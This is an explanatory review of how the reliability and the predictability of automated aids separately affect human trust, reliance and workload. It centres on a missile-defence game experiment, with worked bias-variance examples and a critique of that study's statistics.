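# Predictability and reliability of automated aids: separate effects on human trust, reliance and workload

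## What do reliability and predictability mean in an automated aid?

An automated aid is a machine that advises a person or does part of a task for them. Examples include autopilots, baggage-screening software, parking assistants and language models that answer doctors' questions. All of them make mistakes, so users must keep deciding when to go along with the aid and when to step in. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long treated an aid's performance, usually called its reliability, as a key influence on how much people trust it. A separate property, usually called predictability, is how well a user can foresee what the aid will do, especially when and how it will err.

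Imagine a warehouse dispatcher who can choose between two programs that forecast when a lorry will arrive. One program misses by about five minutes on a typical run, early as often as late. The other always forecasts an arrival about twelve minutes too soon, give or take a minute. On accuracy the erratic program wins easily. But a dispatcher who has watched a few lorries come in can add twelve minutes to every forecast from the lopsided program, and will then miss by about a minute. A standard identity in statistics shows why:

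mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, and variance measures the scatter around it. Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, which comes to 0² + 5² = 25 for the erratic program and 12² + 1² = 145 for the lopsided one. Adding twelve minutes to each of the lopsided program's estimates reduces its 145 to 1, but no fixed correction reduces the erratic program's 25.

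By the arithmetic, a dispatcher would do better with the lopsided program, but this assumes that the dispatcher spots the pattern and does not simply give up on a program that is wrong every time. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a paper on explainable AI, suggests that people may achieve more with a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI than with a complex and more capable one. It bases this on a user study in which people who understood the aid better also worked better with it, but the study did not directly compare the two kinds of AI.

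### Reliability

Reliability is how often an aid is right, or how close it comes, when it works alone. It is measured without a user because a joint score mixes the aid's skill with the user's. For example, in *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) ran the aiming assistants for their missile-shooting game without a player and counted the share of missiles each one hit. The reliable versions hit about 70% and the unreliable ones about 30%.

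Other authors use "reliable" both for a machine that runs without breaking down and for one that makes competent decisions, although a signalling computer that never crashes may still route trains badly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) moves further from the human-factors usage. It studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with many steps, and uses "reliability" as an umbrella term for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, all measured separately from accuracy. On this definition, a weak agent can be highly reliable within its limits. The narrower human-factors sense is more useful for comparing the two lorry programs because it treats reliability and predictability as separate properties.

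### Four meanings of predictability

In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley listed reliability and consistency as separate factors in how well operators monitor a machine. Researchers have since used "consistent" and "predictable" for at least four properties.

An aid's errors may all go the same way, as the lopsided lorry program's do. Daronnat and colleagues call this systematic bias. For example, one of their aiming assistants might always point above and to the right of the missile. They contrast it with random variance, which follows no pattern a player can learn. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) includes an extreme case of systematic bias, an adviser that argues for the wrong answer to every two-choice question. Its reliability is zero, but anyone who notices the pattern can be right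 every time by choosing the other answer.

Knowing the direction of error is less informative for alarms. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) compared a drone-collision warning that tended to miss real dangers with one that tended to give false alarms. If a detector's only errors are false alarms, its user can safely assume there is no danger when it is silent, but still cannot tell which alarms are false.

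An aid's errors may also occur in cases that a user can recognise beforehand. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. Formally, it is a function that takes an input x and the model's output h(x) and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" if not. In their example, a hospital program predicts which patients will need readmission and errs only on young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who has learned this can override the program only for those patients.

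Two features affect how easy such a boundary is to learn. Bansal and colleagues call a boundary parsimonious if a short rule describes it. A rule with two cases, such as "old with high blood pressure, or young with low blood pressure", is less parsimonious. A boundary is stochastic if the rule separates errors from successes imperfectly. If the hospital program started getting one in ten of the young patients with low blood pressure right, it would be slightly more reliable, but its errors would be harder to foresee.

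A user who knows when an aid will fail can sometimes prevent the failure instead of just overriding the aid. In the user study in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, researchers made a game-playing aid fail on purpose, for instance whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant while the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood this rule could avoid the failure by positioning their own units to draw enemies out of that quadrant.

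Steadiness over time is another separate property. A baggage scanner that finds 70% of hidden knives every week has a steady success rate, while one that alternates between 95% and 45% has the same average but is not steady. Security staff can use a steady rate to decide how much checking to do, but not which bags to check. *Trust in automation*, a much-cited 2004 review by Lee and See, mentions a 1993 experiment with a "constant reliability" condition.

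An aid can also be repeatable, meaning that it gives the same output for the same input. Language-model agents often aren't, because they generate text partly by chance. To measure repeatability, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore have very different scores. An agent that solves seven tasks out of ten on every run and fails the other three on every run is 70% accurate and scores 1. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each run of every task is also 70% accurate, but it scores 0.4² = 0.16.

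An aid can have one of these properties and lack the others. The lopsided lorry program always errs in the same direction, but it is wrong about every lorry, so no boundary separates its good cases from its bad ones. If its error varies between eleven and thirteen minutes, it may not be repeatable either. A program that forecasts well except in snow, when it may be an hour early or an hour late, makes recognisable errors, but they have no common direction and its success rate changes with the weather. The baggage scanner can stay at 70% for years while its misses follow no pattern anyone can see.

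A program's repeatability may not help the user at all. The program may apply a fixed rule to details that the user never sees, so that two cases look identical on the screen but the program gets only one right. Bansal and colleagues call this representation mismatch, and it makes even a deterministic program's errors look random to the user.

Rabanser and colleagues use the word "predictability" differently, to mean that an agent's stated confidence matches its success. For example, answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the word in the same way. Accurate confidence scores help a user foresee errors case by case, but they don't give the user a pattern to discover.

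### Trust, reliance and workload

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A dispatcher who can already see the lorry at the gate doesn't need to trust a forecast of when it will arrive. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the aid act or following its advice. Workload is the mental effort a task requires, including the effort of watching and correcting the aid.

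Lee and See separate the attitude of trust from the act of relying on an aid, using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In this scheme, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. After seeing a week of forecasts, the dispatcher comes to believe that the program runs early by a fixed amount. This belief leads to a degree of trust, which leads the dispatcher to intend to plan the loading bay by the corrected times. Whether the dispatcher does so also depends on circumstances. An operator may trust an aid and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Operators' confidence in their own skill also matters, because they may trust a machine but trust themselves more.

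Not everyone separates trust from reliance. Lee and See found that some authors define trust as a willingness to become vulnerable and others as the state of being vulnerable. If trust is the state of depending on the machine, then everyone who leaves an aid in control trusts it by definition, and researchers cannot ask whether trust and reliance ever differ.

Lee and See sort the information that trust rests on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the aid does, such as the dispatcher's record of forecasts and arrivals. Process is how it works, for instance whether it uses live traffic or last year's timetable. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent. Lee and See place reliability and predictability together under performance in their text, but their table of earlier theories puts one author's "predictability" under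 process. Both placements are understandable, because a fixed error of twelve minutes is part of a program's track record and also a clue to how the program works.

### When trust matches the aid

Suppose a program reads handwritten forms for an insurance office and is right 70% of the time. A clerk's trust is calibrated if it matches what the program can do, which here means expecting it to be right on about 70% of forms. In Lee and See's terms, a clerk who treats the program as right on nearly every form overtrusts it, and one who treats it as little better than a guess distrusts it.

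Resolution is how much a person's trust varies with an aid's capability. Suppose the office tries three versions of the program, which get 50%, 70% and 90% of forms right, and the clerk rates trust in them at 6, 6 and 7 out of 11. Resolution is poor because the ratings barely differ despite large differences in capability, even if the rating for the middle version is about right.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the aid or a particular time. If half the forms are in block capitals, where the program is right 95% of the time, and half are in joined handwriting, where it is right 45% of the time, the average is still 70%. A clerk with high functional specificity trusts the program on capitals and doubts it on joined handwriting. With high temporal specificity, the clerk's trust also drops on the morning when the scanner glass is dirty and recovers once someone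 wipes it.

Calibrating trust to a program's average accuracy ignores whether the user can predict where the errors will be. In the same example, the program misreads 60 of 200 forms, 5 in capitals and 55 in joined handwriting. If the clerk checks the 100 forms in joined handwriting and corrects every mistake, 5 errors remain. If the 60 errors were scattered at random, checking any 100 forms would leave 30 on average. The same level of overall trust suits both programs, but only the first lets the clerk concentrate on the forms most likely to contain errors.

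Poor calibration can lead to misuse, which is relying on an aid when one should not, or disuse, which is neglecting or rejecting an aid that would help. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of misuse. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Complacency, which is checking an aid less than its error rate warrants, is a form of misuse that can go unnoticed as long as the aid is right.

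### How researchers measure trust, reliance and workload

Researchers usually measure trust by asking participants to rate it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty measures in use, and the most common was a scale that researchers had devised for their own study, often with a single item. Daronnat and colleagues, for instance, asked players to rate the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11 after each round. Researchers measure reliance from behaviour, by recording how often people agree with the aid's advice or how many seconds they spend in control in its place (override time). More override time means less reliance. The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Many studies report the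 "raw" version, which drops the original weighting of the six scales.

None of the behavioural measures captures trust directly. Kohn and colleagues warn that a busy person may leave the aid alone because they have no attention to spare, which looks the same in the data as confidence in the aid. Researchers who study alarms also use "reliance" more narrowly, to mean deciding to do nothing while the system is silent, and call a response to an alert "compliance". Jackson and colleagues found more compliance with the miss-prone warning and more reliance with the one prone to false alarms, although trust ratings fell by similar amounts for both. Override time is also hard to interpret when errors are systematic. A player who knows that an aiming assistant always points too high must still take the controls to lower the aim, so some of the override time reflects the correction needed rather than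 distrust.

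## How can an experiment change one property and hold the other still?

To isolate the effect of predictability, an experimenter needs two aids that perform equally well on their own but differ in how easily a user can foresee their errors. Otherwise, any difference in trust or performance might come from reliability. One way to build such a pair is to give one aid a systematic bias and the other random scatter, then adjust the amounts until both score the same, as Daronnat and colleagues did in their missile game. Mean squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance, so the two aids can have equal error even though a user can foresee the biased aid's errors more easily.

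### Which part of an error can a user remove?

Let e be an aid's error on one occasion, for instance the number of pixels by which it aims too far to the right. Let b be the average of e over many occasions, which is the bias. Each error is then the bias plus a leftover, e = b + (e − b), and squaring it gives

e² = b² + 2b(e − b) + (e − b)²

The next step is to average each term over many occasions. The first term, b², is constant. The leftovers average to zero by the definition of b, so the middle term vanishes. The average of the last term is the variance, σ², where σ (the standard deviation) measures the typical size of the scatter. This gives the identity used for the lorry forecasts:

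mean squared error = b² + σ²

Suppose the user shifts every aim by the same amount, c. The bias becomes b − c and the leftovers stay as they were, so the mean squared error becomes (b − c)² + σ². The smallest error a fixed shift can achieve is σ², when c = b, because moving every shot 30 pixels to the left does not bring the shots closer to one another. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies the same split to the errors of large language models.

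To reduce the scatter, a user needs information about the individual case. A player who sees that the crosshair is in the wrong place can correct that one shot, whether or not the aid's errors follow a pattern. Such corrections are difficult in the missile game because the missiles move and the player's projectiles take time to arrive, so the player must aim ahead of the missiles. The split therefore measures how much a user can gain from learning the pattern in an aid's errors, and excludes any gain from seeing and correcting individual errors.

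### A worked aiming example

Suppose two aids aim along a single line, and a shot hits if it lands within 45 pixels of the target, the explosion radius in the game that Daronnat and colleagues built. The biased aid aims 30 pixels too far to the right on average, with a scatter of 10 pixels, while the scattered aid has no bias and a scatter of 31.6 pixels. Both have a mean squared error of about 1,000, since 30² + 10² = 1,000 and 31.6² ≈ 1,000.

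Their hit rates differ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the biased aid misses only when a shot lands more than 15 pixels (1.5 standard deviations) to the right of its usual position. This happens on about 7% of shots, so the aid hits 93%. The scattered aid misses when it strays more than 45 pixels (1.42 standard deviations) in either direction, and it hits about 85%. The two measures give different results because an error of 100 pixels adds far more to squared error than an error of 46, but in both cases the explosion misses the target.

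An experimenter who wants equal hit rates must therefore make the biased aid worse. Raising its bias to about 35 pixels is enough.

| Aid | Bias (pixels) | Scatter (pixels) | Mean squared error | Hits alone | Hits once the user subtracts the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 30 | 10 | 1,000 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| Biased, adjusted to match | 34.8 | 10 | 1,311 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| Scattered | 0 | 31.6 | 1,000 | 85% | 85% |

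The last column applies to a user who knows the bias exactly, but real users must estimate it from the errors they see. The average of n errors has a standard error of σ/√n, which for the biased aid is 10 pixels after one shot, 5 after four and 2 after twenty-five. Subtracting this estimate from the next shot leaves a mean squared error of σ²(1 + 1/n). Even a user who watches one shot and corrects the next by the error they saw would hit about 99.9% of the time.

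The same habit lowers the hit rate of the scattered aid. A player who corrects each shot by the previous shot's error would reduce it from 85% to about 69%, and one who corrects by the average of the last four errors would reduce it to about 80%. New users don't know which kind of aid they have. After four shots from the scattered aid, the average error is more than 16 pixels from zero about a third of the time, which could easily look like a bias.

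Real players judge errors by eye and move the crosshair by hand, so their corrections are rougher than this, but often good enough. If the player's adjustments add a scatter of 15 pixels, the combined scatter is √(10² + 15²), or about 18 pixels, and the team still hits about 99% of its targets.

### Equal alone, unequal in a team

The experimenter matches the two aids so that each hits 85% of targets on its own. A user who has learned the biased aid's bias can correct for it and hit nearly all the targets, but the same user with the scattered aid still hits 85%. The aids therefore have equal accuracy alone, but differ by nearly 15 percentage points when paired with this user.

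If people then do better with the biased aid, this may be because they could correct its errors. The result would not show that they value predictability for its own sake, or that they would trust a predictable aid more when its predictability did not help them. Trust ratings given at the end of a round have the same problem, because by then players have seen how well they did with the aid.

An experimenter cannot match two aids on both solo accuracy and team potential if they differ in bias. The hit rate after correction depends only on the scatter, so two aids with the same potential must have the same scatter, and the one with the larger bias then hits fewer targets alone. The experimenter could instead stop people from correcting the aid. They could watch it aim and rate it, or accept and reject its shots, but not move the crosshair. The experimenter could also compare each team with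 its aid's ceiling. A team that hits 90% with the matched biased aid has exceeded the scattered aid's ceiling but achieved only a third of the improvement available to it.

How far this affects the missile game depends on how large the biases were. *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020), the first report of the experiment, states that the bias changed how the agents aimed but not how well they performed, which depended only on the random variance. A figure caption in the same paper instead links greater bias to lower accuracy, and implies that bias and variance rose together. The descriptions of the agents do not give the size of the bias or the variance.

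In the one-dimensional example, the gain from correcting a bias depends on the sizes of the bias and the scatter. An unbiased aid that hits 70% of its targets has a scatter of about 43 pixels. Adding a bias of 10 pixels reduces its hit rate to 69%, and a bias of 30 pixels reduces it to 59%, so a bias can leave performance almost unchanged only if it is small compared with the scatter. A player would need about nineteen shots to estimate the 10-pixel bias to within 10 pixels, and would gain only one percentage point from correcting it. An aid with a bias of 40 pixels and a scatter of 9.5 pixels also hits 70%, but correcting its bias would bring the team close to 100%. Correction could therefore easily explain a large advantage for the game's biased agents if they resembled this second aid, but could hardly explain it if they resembled the aid with the 10-pixel bias. The real game has two dimensions,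 so the exact figures would differ, but the same trade-off applies.

Changing reliability can also change predictability. Daronnat and colleagues made agents less reliable by increasing their scatter, which makes any bias harder to see. In one dimension, an aid with a bias of 50 pixels and a scatter of 10 hits about 30% of its targets, and so does an aid with a bias of 55 and a scatter of 100. If a user corrects for the bias, the first aid's hit rate rises to nearly 100%, but the second's rises to only 35%. Both aids are systematically biased and equally unreliable, but only the first is usefully predictable because its scatter is small.

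Players' ratings suggest that the unreliable agents had this problem. Daronnat's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, covers the same experiment and reports how strongly players agreed that each agent was very unpredictable. Among the reliable agents, the biased one scored 3.33 and the unbiased one 4.17, so players found the biased agent easier to predict. Among the unreliable agents, the biased one scored 5.80 and the unbiased one 5.53, a small difference in the opposite direction. Lowering reliability raised the ratings more than removing the bias did. Players therefore did not experience reliability and bias as separate properties, even though the program varied them independently.

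### Does a non-significant difference show that two aids are equal?

Daronnat and colleagues tested whether agents at the same level of reliability were equally good by comparing their hit rates in simulated rounds. They used t-tests, which measure how surprising a difference would be if the true difference were zero. Each comparison gave p > 0.05, and they treated the agents as matched.

Researchers commonly take a non-significant difference to mean that two sets match. In *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, Sassenhagen and Alday (2016) examined how language researchers check that two sets of words or two groups of people are alike. Of 86 articles in one journal that reported such characteristics, 58 ran significance tests on them, and 47 of those drew this conclusion. Sassenhagen and Alday object that a non-significant result means only that the evidence is too weak to rule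 out equality. The result also depends on sample size, so a test can miss a large difference in a small sample or detect a trivial one in a very large sample.

Another of their objections carries less weight here. They argue that a researcher who has already chosen a fixed list of words should just compare those words, because a significance test is about a wider population that nobody will use. But simulated rounds are random samples of what an agent will do, and the agent will make new errors with a real player, so it makes sense to estimate its underlying hit rate.

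Sample size remains a serious problem. A full session of the missile game has 157 missiles. Suppose one agent has a true hit rate of 70% and another 65%, and an experimenter compares them over one session each. The standard error of the difference is about 5.3 percentage points, slightly more than the difference, so a test at the usual 5% level would detect it only about 16% of the time. Daronnat and colleagues report neither the number of simulated rounds nor the size of the differences they found, so their test may have been much more sensitive than this one or no better.

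*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, warns against the common mistake of reading p > 0.05 as "no effect" and recommends an equivalence test instead. Before seeing the results, the experimenter chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say three percentage points, because a margin chosen afterwards could be picked to fit the results. The experimenter then runs two one-sided tests, one to check whether the data rule out an advantage of three points or more for the first agent, and the other to check the same for the second agent. If both tests succeed, the experimenter can conclude that the true difference is smaller than three points. With too few data the tests fail, so a small sample no longer counts in favour of equality.

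If two agents both hit 70% of missiles, an equivalence test with a margin of three percentage points needs about 5,000 missiles per agent to have a 90% chance of showing that their hit rates are equivalent. That takes about 32 sessions per agent, which is a lot for human players but easy to simulate. Three points would also be a sensible margin for this game, because players' hit rate is about ten points higher with the reliable biased agent than with its unbiased counterpart.

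Sassenhagen and Alday prefer to report the size of any remaining difference and include it in the statistical model of the results. With only two agents at each level of reliability, the model could not separate the effect of a small difference in hit rate from the effect of the bias, because each agent has only one solo hit rate. To separate them, an experimenter would need several agents with different mixtures of bias and scatter.

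### Designs that test other kinds of predictability

Varying bias and scatter suits aids that give a position or a number. For an aid that is either right or wrong, an experimenter can keep the number of errors fixed and change where they fall. The errors may all fall on one side of a sharp boundary that users can recognise, or be spread at random. This comparison tests whether people can predict which cases an aid will get wrong. The experimenter can also script the errors so that each aid makes exactly the same number, which removes the need for a statistical test of equality.

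A factory game used by Bansal and colleagues shows how much a player's earnings can depend on where an AI's errors fall. In the game, an AI called Marvin judges whether each object on a production line is defective. The player can accept its verdict or press a button that computes the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and pressing the button earns nothing.

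Suppose 100 objects pass, 20 of them small circles, and Marvin is right about 80 objects. If its 20 errors are exactly the small circles, a player who knows this can press the button for those and accept the rest, earning $3.20. If 14 of the errors are small circles and 6 are scattered among the other objects, the same strategy earns $2.00. If all 20 errors are scattered at random, accepting every verdict earns nothing on average, which is no better than always pressing the button. Marvin is 80% accurate in all three cases, so, as in the aiming example, aids that perform equally well alone can differ in what a team can achieve with them.

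Blurring a boundary can also change accuracy by accident. Bansal and colleagues set Marvin to err on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted a rule and on no others. In a fourth condition, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest. If a fifth of the objects fit the rule, Marvin's accuracy in these four conditions is 80%, 83%, 86% and 71%. To change only the sharpness of the boundary, an experimenter must compensate for the change in accuracy, for instance by changing how often objects that fit the rule appear.

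Some experiments hold performance roughly level and change the kind of error. In *Impact of agents' errors on performance, reliance and trust in human-agent collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey compared agents that chose targets in the wrong order, overlooked targets or aimed less accurately. Such a comparison can show which errors people mind most. It is relevant to predictability only if one kind of error is easier to foresee, which the experimenter would have to measure separately.

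Another design keeps an aid's average accuracy the same but makes its accuracy either steady or variable over time. This tests whether people can foresee how often the aid will fail in the next period. Researchers have used the design mainly to study whether steady accuracy makes people check the aid less.

A variable aid may still be the more useful one if its changes follow a pattern. If each week's bags contain 100 knives, the baggage scanner with a steady 70% success rate and the one that alternates weekly between 95% and 45% both miss 60 knives in a fortnight. Staff who have time to search half the bags by hand would find about 30 of the 60 that the steady scanner missed. With the alternating scanner, they could find 55 if they knew the schedule, by searching every bag in the bad week and none in the good week. If they didn't know the schedule, they would do no better than with the steady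 scanner. An experimenter who wants a variable aid to be unpredictable must therefore make its changes irregular as well as large.

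## What happened when both were varied in the same experiment?

Daronnat and colleagues varied an agent's reliability and predictability in the same missile-defence game, with the same thirty players. Their 2020 and 2021 papers and Daronnat's thesis report the same data, so they count as one result. Among reliable agents, players did better with the one whose errors went the same way each time and trusted it more. But reliability had the larger average effect on every measure, and players trusted an accurate but erratic agent far more than an inaccurate but consistent one.

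### Who aims and who fires

Missiles fall from the top of the screen towards a row of cities, and the player destroys them with projectiles from a single gun turret. The agent steers the crosshair. It targets the oldest missile first, calculates where that missile will be when a projectile can reach it, adds an error to the position and moves the crosshair there. Daronnat and colleagues let only the player fire, to make it harder for players to become complacent.

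Players overrode the agent by moving the crosshair with a controller stick, and the game recorded the override time in each round. The game also displayed short messages, such as "fire now!" when the agent was in position. Daronnat removed these messages from later experiments because they might distract players or make the agents seem human. A player who followed the prompt with an unreliable agent would have missed about seven times in ten, so the prompt may have lowered trust more than the errors alone would have.

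One agent aimed perfectly and four were imperfect, two at each of two reliability levels. In each pair, one agent had a systematic bias as well as random scatter, and the other had only scatter. For each player, the game randomly picked one of four diagonal directions for the bias and kept it fixed.

Most of the players were postgraduate students, and their ages ranged from 19 to 38. Each played one session alone and then one with each agent, and the order of the agents varied between players. The researchers told them they could correct the agent's aim whenever they liked. A session had three 90-second rounds. Missiles appeared every four seconds in the easy round, every two seconds in the medium round and every second in the hard round, where they also fell twice as fast as in the easy one. Players rated their trust after every round and their workload after every session.

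### Results for each agent

In the table below, recall is the share of incoming missiles that the player and agent together destroyed. Override time is in seconds per 90-second round. For the session without an agent, it is the time the player spent steering. The names in brackets are the ones players saw.

| Agent | Hits alone | Recall | Override time | Trust (1 to 11) | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
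| Reliable and predictable (Alpha) | about 70% | 0.82 | 5.34 | 7.82 | 9.64 |
| Reliable but erratic (Gamma) | about 70% | 0.72 | 10.61 | 6.28 | 11.57 |
| Unreliable but predictable (Beta) | about 30% | 0.60 | 24.18 | 2.16 | 14.62 |
| Unreliable and erratic (Delta) | about 30% | 0.58 | 27.68 | 2.17 | 15.47 |
| Flawless (Epsilon) | no aiming errors | 0.98 | 1.02 | 10.61 | 4.79 |
| No agent | – | 0.64 | 25.12 | – | – |

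The workload scores come from NASA-TLX ratings on a scale up to 21. Daronnat's thesis gives the mean of each rating, and the published scores match the average of five of them, excluding physical demand.

Trust averaged 7.05 for the two reliable agents and about 2.17 for the two unreliable ones, so the average effect of reliability was about 4.9 points. The average effect of predictability was about 0.8 points, the difference between the two biased agents, at 4.99, and the two unbiased ones, at about 4.23. The next table gives both average effects for the other measures and also splits the effect of predictability by level of reliability.

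| Measure | Average effect of reliability | Average effect of predictability | Effect of predictability, reliable agents | Effect of predictability, unreliable agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | +0.18 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Override time (seconds) | −18.0 | −4.4 | −5.3 | −3.5 |
| Trust (points) | +4.9 | +0.8 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Workload (points) | −4.4 | −1.4 | −1.9 | −0.9 |

On average, reliability raised trust about six times as much as predictability did, and affected the other measures three or four times as much. These ratios depend on the levels the researchers chose. If they had compared agents that hit 70% and 60% instead of 70% and 30%, the effect of reliability would probably have been much smaller.

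The effect of predictability was also less even than the averages suggest. Between the two reliable agents, predictability raised trust from 6.28 to 7.82, and the published p-value of 0.0011 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.4 points for this difference. Daronnat also reports that if one score were picked at random for each agent, the predictable agent would have the higher trust rating about 72% of the time, the lower override time equally often, and the lower workload score about 60% of the time. Players found working with the predictable agent less mentally demanding, less rushed and less frustrating than working with the erratic one, and they felt more successful with it.

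Trust did not differ between the two unreliable agents. Workload was slightly lower with the predictable one, mainly because players found it less mentally demanding (71 versus 79 out of 100). Their frustration was about 67 with both.

Players seem to have stopped relying on the unreliable agents. They steered for 24 seconds of each round with one and 28 with the other, about as long as with no agent. They also destroyed a slightly smaller share of the missiles than they had alone. Players always played alone first, so they had more practice by the time they used the agents. The comparison may therefore understate the harm from the unreliable agents, and practice may explain part of the improvement with the reliable ones. Practice is less of a problem for comparisons between agents, because their order varied.

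### Accurate but erratic, or consistent but inaccurate?

The design also allows a direct comparison of reliability and predictability. One agent hits about 70% of missiles but errs in no particular direction, while another hits about 30% but always errs in the same direction. The more accurate but erratic agent did better on recall (0.72 against 0.60), override time (10.6 seconds against 24.2), trust (6.28 against 2.16) and workload (11.57 against 14.62). The two were close only on precision, the share of shots that destroyed a missile (0.53 against 0.50).

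Players were therefore right to rely more on the accurate agent, even though its errors were harder to predict. It raised their recall to 0.72, from 0.64 when they played alone, while the consistent but inaccurate agent lowered it to 0.60. Knowing the direction of an agent's errors helped players little when most shots missed.

But with a gap as large as 40 percentage points, we can infer little about closer choices. To decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for predictable errors, a designer would need to know the hit rate at which a predictable agent does exactly as well as an erratic agent that hits 70%. In this experiment, a predictable agent with a 30% hit rate did worse than that erratic agent and one with a 70% hit rate did better, so the break-even rate is somewhere between 30% and 70%.

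One could guess the size of the predictability effect by drawing a straight line between the scores of the two predictable agents. Trust rises from 2.16 to 7.82 along this line and reaches 6.28, the erratic agent's score, at a hit rate of about 59%. The same calculation gives 59% for override time, 54% for workload and 52% for recall. On this guess, making errors predictable would offset a loss of 11 to 18 percentage points in accuracy.

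However, nothing in the data shows that trust rises in a straight line with hit rate. If trust stayed flat up to a hit rate of 60% and then climbed steeply, the break-even point would be about 67%, and predictability would be worth only three percentage points. If trust climbed steeply between 30% and 40% and then levelled off, the break-even point would be about 37%, and predictability would be worth 33 percentage points. Testing agents that hit 40%, 50% and 60% of missiles would have narrowed this range.

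Daronnat nevertheless recommends that, beyond a certain level of reliability, designers should favour predictable and easily understood behaviour over further gains in reliability. The experiment gives this some support, since predictability helped most when the agents were already reliable. But it doesn't show at what level designers should switch priorities, or how much reliability they could safely give up.

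### Which agent was which?

Errors in the descriptions of the agents could mislead a reader about the main result. In the methods text of their 2020 paper, Daronnat and colleagues write that they tuned Beta and Delta to hit about 70% of missiles and Alpha and Gamma to hit about 30%, but their results tables and discussion show the reverse. They repeat the sentence in their 2021 paper, a few paragraphs after describing Alpha and Gamma as the high performers.

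The tables must be right, because players would hardly have acted and scored as they did if Beta and Delta had been the accurate pair. They rated their trust in these two agents at barely 2 out of 11, took over from them for as long as they steered when playing alone, and hit fewer missiles than with Alpha or Gamma. The 2020 tables also list a higher variance for Beta and Delta, which makes an agent less accurate.

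Daronnat's thesis repeats this mistake and adds another. A list of the agents describes Alpha and Beta as having low predictability and Gamma and Delta as having high predictability. This is almost certainly a slip, so the published direction of the effect stands. If the list were correct, the experiment would have shown that players trust an erratic agent more than a predictable one. The paragraph just before the list and the tables of results give the opposite labels, and a summary of all the agents in the thesis pairs the 70% hit rate with systematic bias in the first agent. Players also rated Alpha as less unpredictable than Gamma.

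### Problems with the statistical tests

The cell means in Daronnat and colleagues' 2021 paper show a larger effect on trust for reliability (4.9 points) than for predictability (0.8 points). The F values for each property's overall effect on trust are in the opposite order, at 28.4 for reliability and 139.3 for predictability. F compares the variation that a property explains with the variation left over, and a larger F means stronger evidence of an effect. A reader who saw only the F values could easily conclude that predictability matters more for trust.

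These F values are hard to reconcile with the means. In a balanced experiment with two levels of each property and the same residual variance in both tests, F is proportional to the square of the effect. Reliability's effect on trust is about 6.4 times as large as predictability's, so its F should be about 41 times as large, but the reported F is only a fifth of predictability's. The F values for recall are also in the wrong order, with 237.8 for predictability and 175.1 for reliability, although reliability had three times the effect.

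The researchers counted the flawless agent as one of the reliable agents in the reliability test, so the test did not compare two matched pairs. This does not explain the reversed order, because adding the flawless agent raises the reliable agents' average trust from 7.05 to 8.24, which should have made the case for reliability even stronger. The flawless agent was also the most predictable, but the paper names only Alpha and Beta as the highly predictable agents. The thesis drops these tests. Until someone recomputes them, the cell means are a better guide to which property mattered more.

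The pairwise comparisons hold up better, with some exceptions. Daronnat and colleagues state that they corrected for making many comparisons, using the Bonferroni method, which in effect multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Their p-values for workload are 0.0061 for the two reliable agents and 0.0473 for the two unreliable ones. The thesis gives t values of 2.96 and 2.07 for the same comparisons, and with thirty players these correspond to p-values of 0.006 and 0.047 before any correction. (The thesis itself prints p < 0.0001 for both, which cannot be right.)

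The small reduction in workload with the predictable, unreliable agent is therefore doubtful. Correcting for just two comparisons would raise its p-value to about 0.09. The workload difference between the reliable agents would remain significant after correcting for two comparisons (p about 0.012), but would narrowly miss significance after correcting for all ten pairs of agents (p about 0.06). The differences in trust and recall between the reliable agents would remain significant after either correction.

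The result for override time with the unreliable agents is similarly doubtful. The published table marks the difference between 24.2 and 27.7 seconds as significant, but according to the text, only the difference between the reliable agents was significant. According to the text of both papers, players also shot more precisely with either reliable agent than alone, but in the table precision was 0.57 alone, 0.60 with the predictable reliable agent and 0.53 with the erratic one.

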